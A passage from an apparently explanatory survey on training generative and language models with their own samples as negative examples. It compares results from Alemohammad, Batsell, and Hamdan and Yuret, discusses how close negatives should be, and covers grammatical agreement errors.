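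If 80% of the real pictures were dogs, the same reversal would do harm. Alemohammad and colleagues proved that a small reversal helps if the sampling settings push the model further in the direction of its error and the error is small enough. They argue that good generators with the usual settings typically meet both conditions. With settings that favour improbable outputs, the reversal would make the generator worse.

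The settings matter even more for a language model. If a model trained with the ordinary loss generates text exactly according to its own probabilities, the average gradient on that text is zero, so reversing it would have no effect apart from chance variation.

The table shows results for several kinds of generator, as Fréchet inception distances (lower is better).

| Generator | Pictures | Before | After |
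|---|---|---|---|
| EDM-VP (diffusion) | CIFAR-10 | 1.78 | 1.38 |
| EDM-VP (diffusion) | Faces | 2.39 | 1.12 |
| Flow matching | CIFAR-10 | 3.5 | 2.32 |
| IMM (eight steps) | ImageNet | 1.98 | 1.46 |
| VAR-d16 (autoregressive) | ImageNet | 3.30 | 2.01 |
| xAR-B (autoregressive) | ImageNet | 1.72 | 1.31 |
| xAR-L (autoregressive) | ImageNet | 1.28 | 1.02 |

VAR and xAR come closest to language models, because they generate an image through a sequence of predictions, each based on the earlier ones. But each prediction covers more than one token (VAR, for example, predicts the whole image at one resolution and then at the next), and the experiments included no text.

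The extra training took only 0.36% of the original computation for xAR-L, and 1,000 samples were enough to bring that model to a Fréchet distance of 1.05. Alemohammad and colleagues say the method needs no additional real data, but they chose w by the Fréchet distance, which compares the output with real pictures.

They also ran a kind of control that the trigram experiments lacked. When they replaced the generator's samples with real pictures that a program had corrupted, the reversal brought no improvement. Samples from other generators helped, but less than the model's own. One diffusion model improved from 1.97 to 1.38 with its own samples, to 1.59 with samples from a flow-matching model and to 1.80 with samples from IMM. The improvement therefore came from the particular errors in the samples, some of which the generators shared.

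### Making the samples worse on purpose

Batsell, Walker and Baraniuk (2026), in *Improving Generative Model Self-Training with Geometrically Modified Outputs*, strengthened this effect by exaggerating the flaws in the samples, much as Negative Self-Distillation prompts a model to reason badly. They worked with generators that turn a list of random numbers into a picture in one step. Small changes to the numbers alter the picture strongly in some directions and weakly in others. Self-training makes a generator depend more and more on a few strong directions, so they altered the samples in the same way. If σ₁ is the strength of the strongest direction and σ_k that of any other, the new strengths are

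$$\tilde\sigma_1^2=\sigma_1^2+\alpha\sum_{k\ge 2}\sigma_k^2,\qquad \tilde\sigma_k^2=(1-\alpha)\,\sigma_k^2$$

where α is the share of squared strength that moves to the strongest direction.

On five ImageNet generators, altered samples gave better results than ordinary ones. The score of the one-step version of IMM, where lower is better, fell from 8.34 to 7.32 with ordinary samples and to 6.25 with altered ones. Most of the other gains were small. In one case, the score fell from 3.97 to 3.74 with ordinary samples and to 3.70 with altered ones, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs.

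Random noise of the same size helped less than the targeted change. Tuning α gave the altered samples an extra chance to do well, but Batsell and colleagues report that with α fixed at 0.1, the altered samples still beat ordinary ones on four of the five generators. Slight exaggeration worked best, with α between 0.05 and 0.2.

### How close the negatives should be

Hamdan and Yuret made the most direct comparison of near and distant negatives. They scored answers with two copies of a model, one trained on right answers and one on wrong ones. Wrong answers to other science questions helped more than unrelated text but less than plausible wrong answers to the same question.

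The method needed very few negatives. Increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 took only eight more training steps and raised accuracy by nearly 15 points. Doubling the number of right answers typically added less than one point. Hamdan and Yuret estimated that in this range a negative example was worth up to ten times as much as a positive one. They got similar results when they skipped the training on right answers and used the original model instead.

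They conclude that the model had already learned the right answers and that the negatives trained it to distinguish them from plausible wrong ones. Training on right answers had barely lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones, but the copy trained only on wrong answers gave right answers a lower probability than before.

But this copy may partly have learned what the wrong options in a test look like. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a text, where a language model wrote the wrong endings, accuracy rose from 83% to 96%. Such a shortcut would explain why a few hundred examples were enough. It does not explain everything, because wrong answers to other science questions have the same style but helped less. Training on negatives from a different source than the test's wrong options would show how much of the gain comes from style.

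These results seem to conflict with the experiments of 2020, where bigram negatives were too easy and 4-gram negatives did harm. The difference is that the newer methods cancel what negatives share with good text. Hamdan and Yuret subtract two models, so anything to which both assign equal probability cancels. In SPIN, the old version's probabilities produce the same cancellation, and in Neon, correct samples produce no average gradient to reverse. The unlikelihood loss does not cancel the shared parts, so it penalises more correct English as the negatives get closer to real text. Close negatives therefore help only when the loss cancels what they share with the positive data.

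### Who chooses the shortcut

A strong model's own samples contain its errors in proportion to how often it makes them. They can therefore serve as negatives even when nobody knows what the errors are, and they adapt as the model improves. Samples from a trigram model instead repeat one known flaw, caused by its short window. A researcher who switches to the strong model's own samples no longer decides which shortcut the model unlearns.

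Few of a strong model's own samples are likely to contain agreement errors. Wick and colleagues' large LSTM, trained without negatives, chose the wrong verb form in about 3.3% of test sentences with an attractor, and only 5% of the sentences had one. If its samples had similar proportions, about one in 600 would contain such an error. Differences in length, tone or favourite phrases would be far more common, and training would mostly correct those, as SPIN did when its model learned to open with a disclaimer. A trigram model, by comparison, picks the verb without seeing the subject whenever the subject is more than two words back.

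One could search the model's samples for sentences with agreement errors and use only those as negatives, as Adolphs and colleagues did with unsafe replies. The negatives would then be close to real text and specific to one fault, but finding them would require a program that recognises the fault, which was unnecessary with the trigram model.
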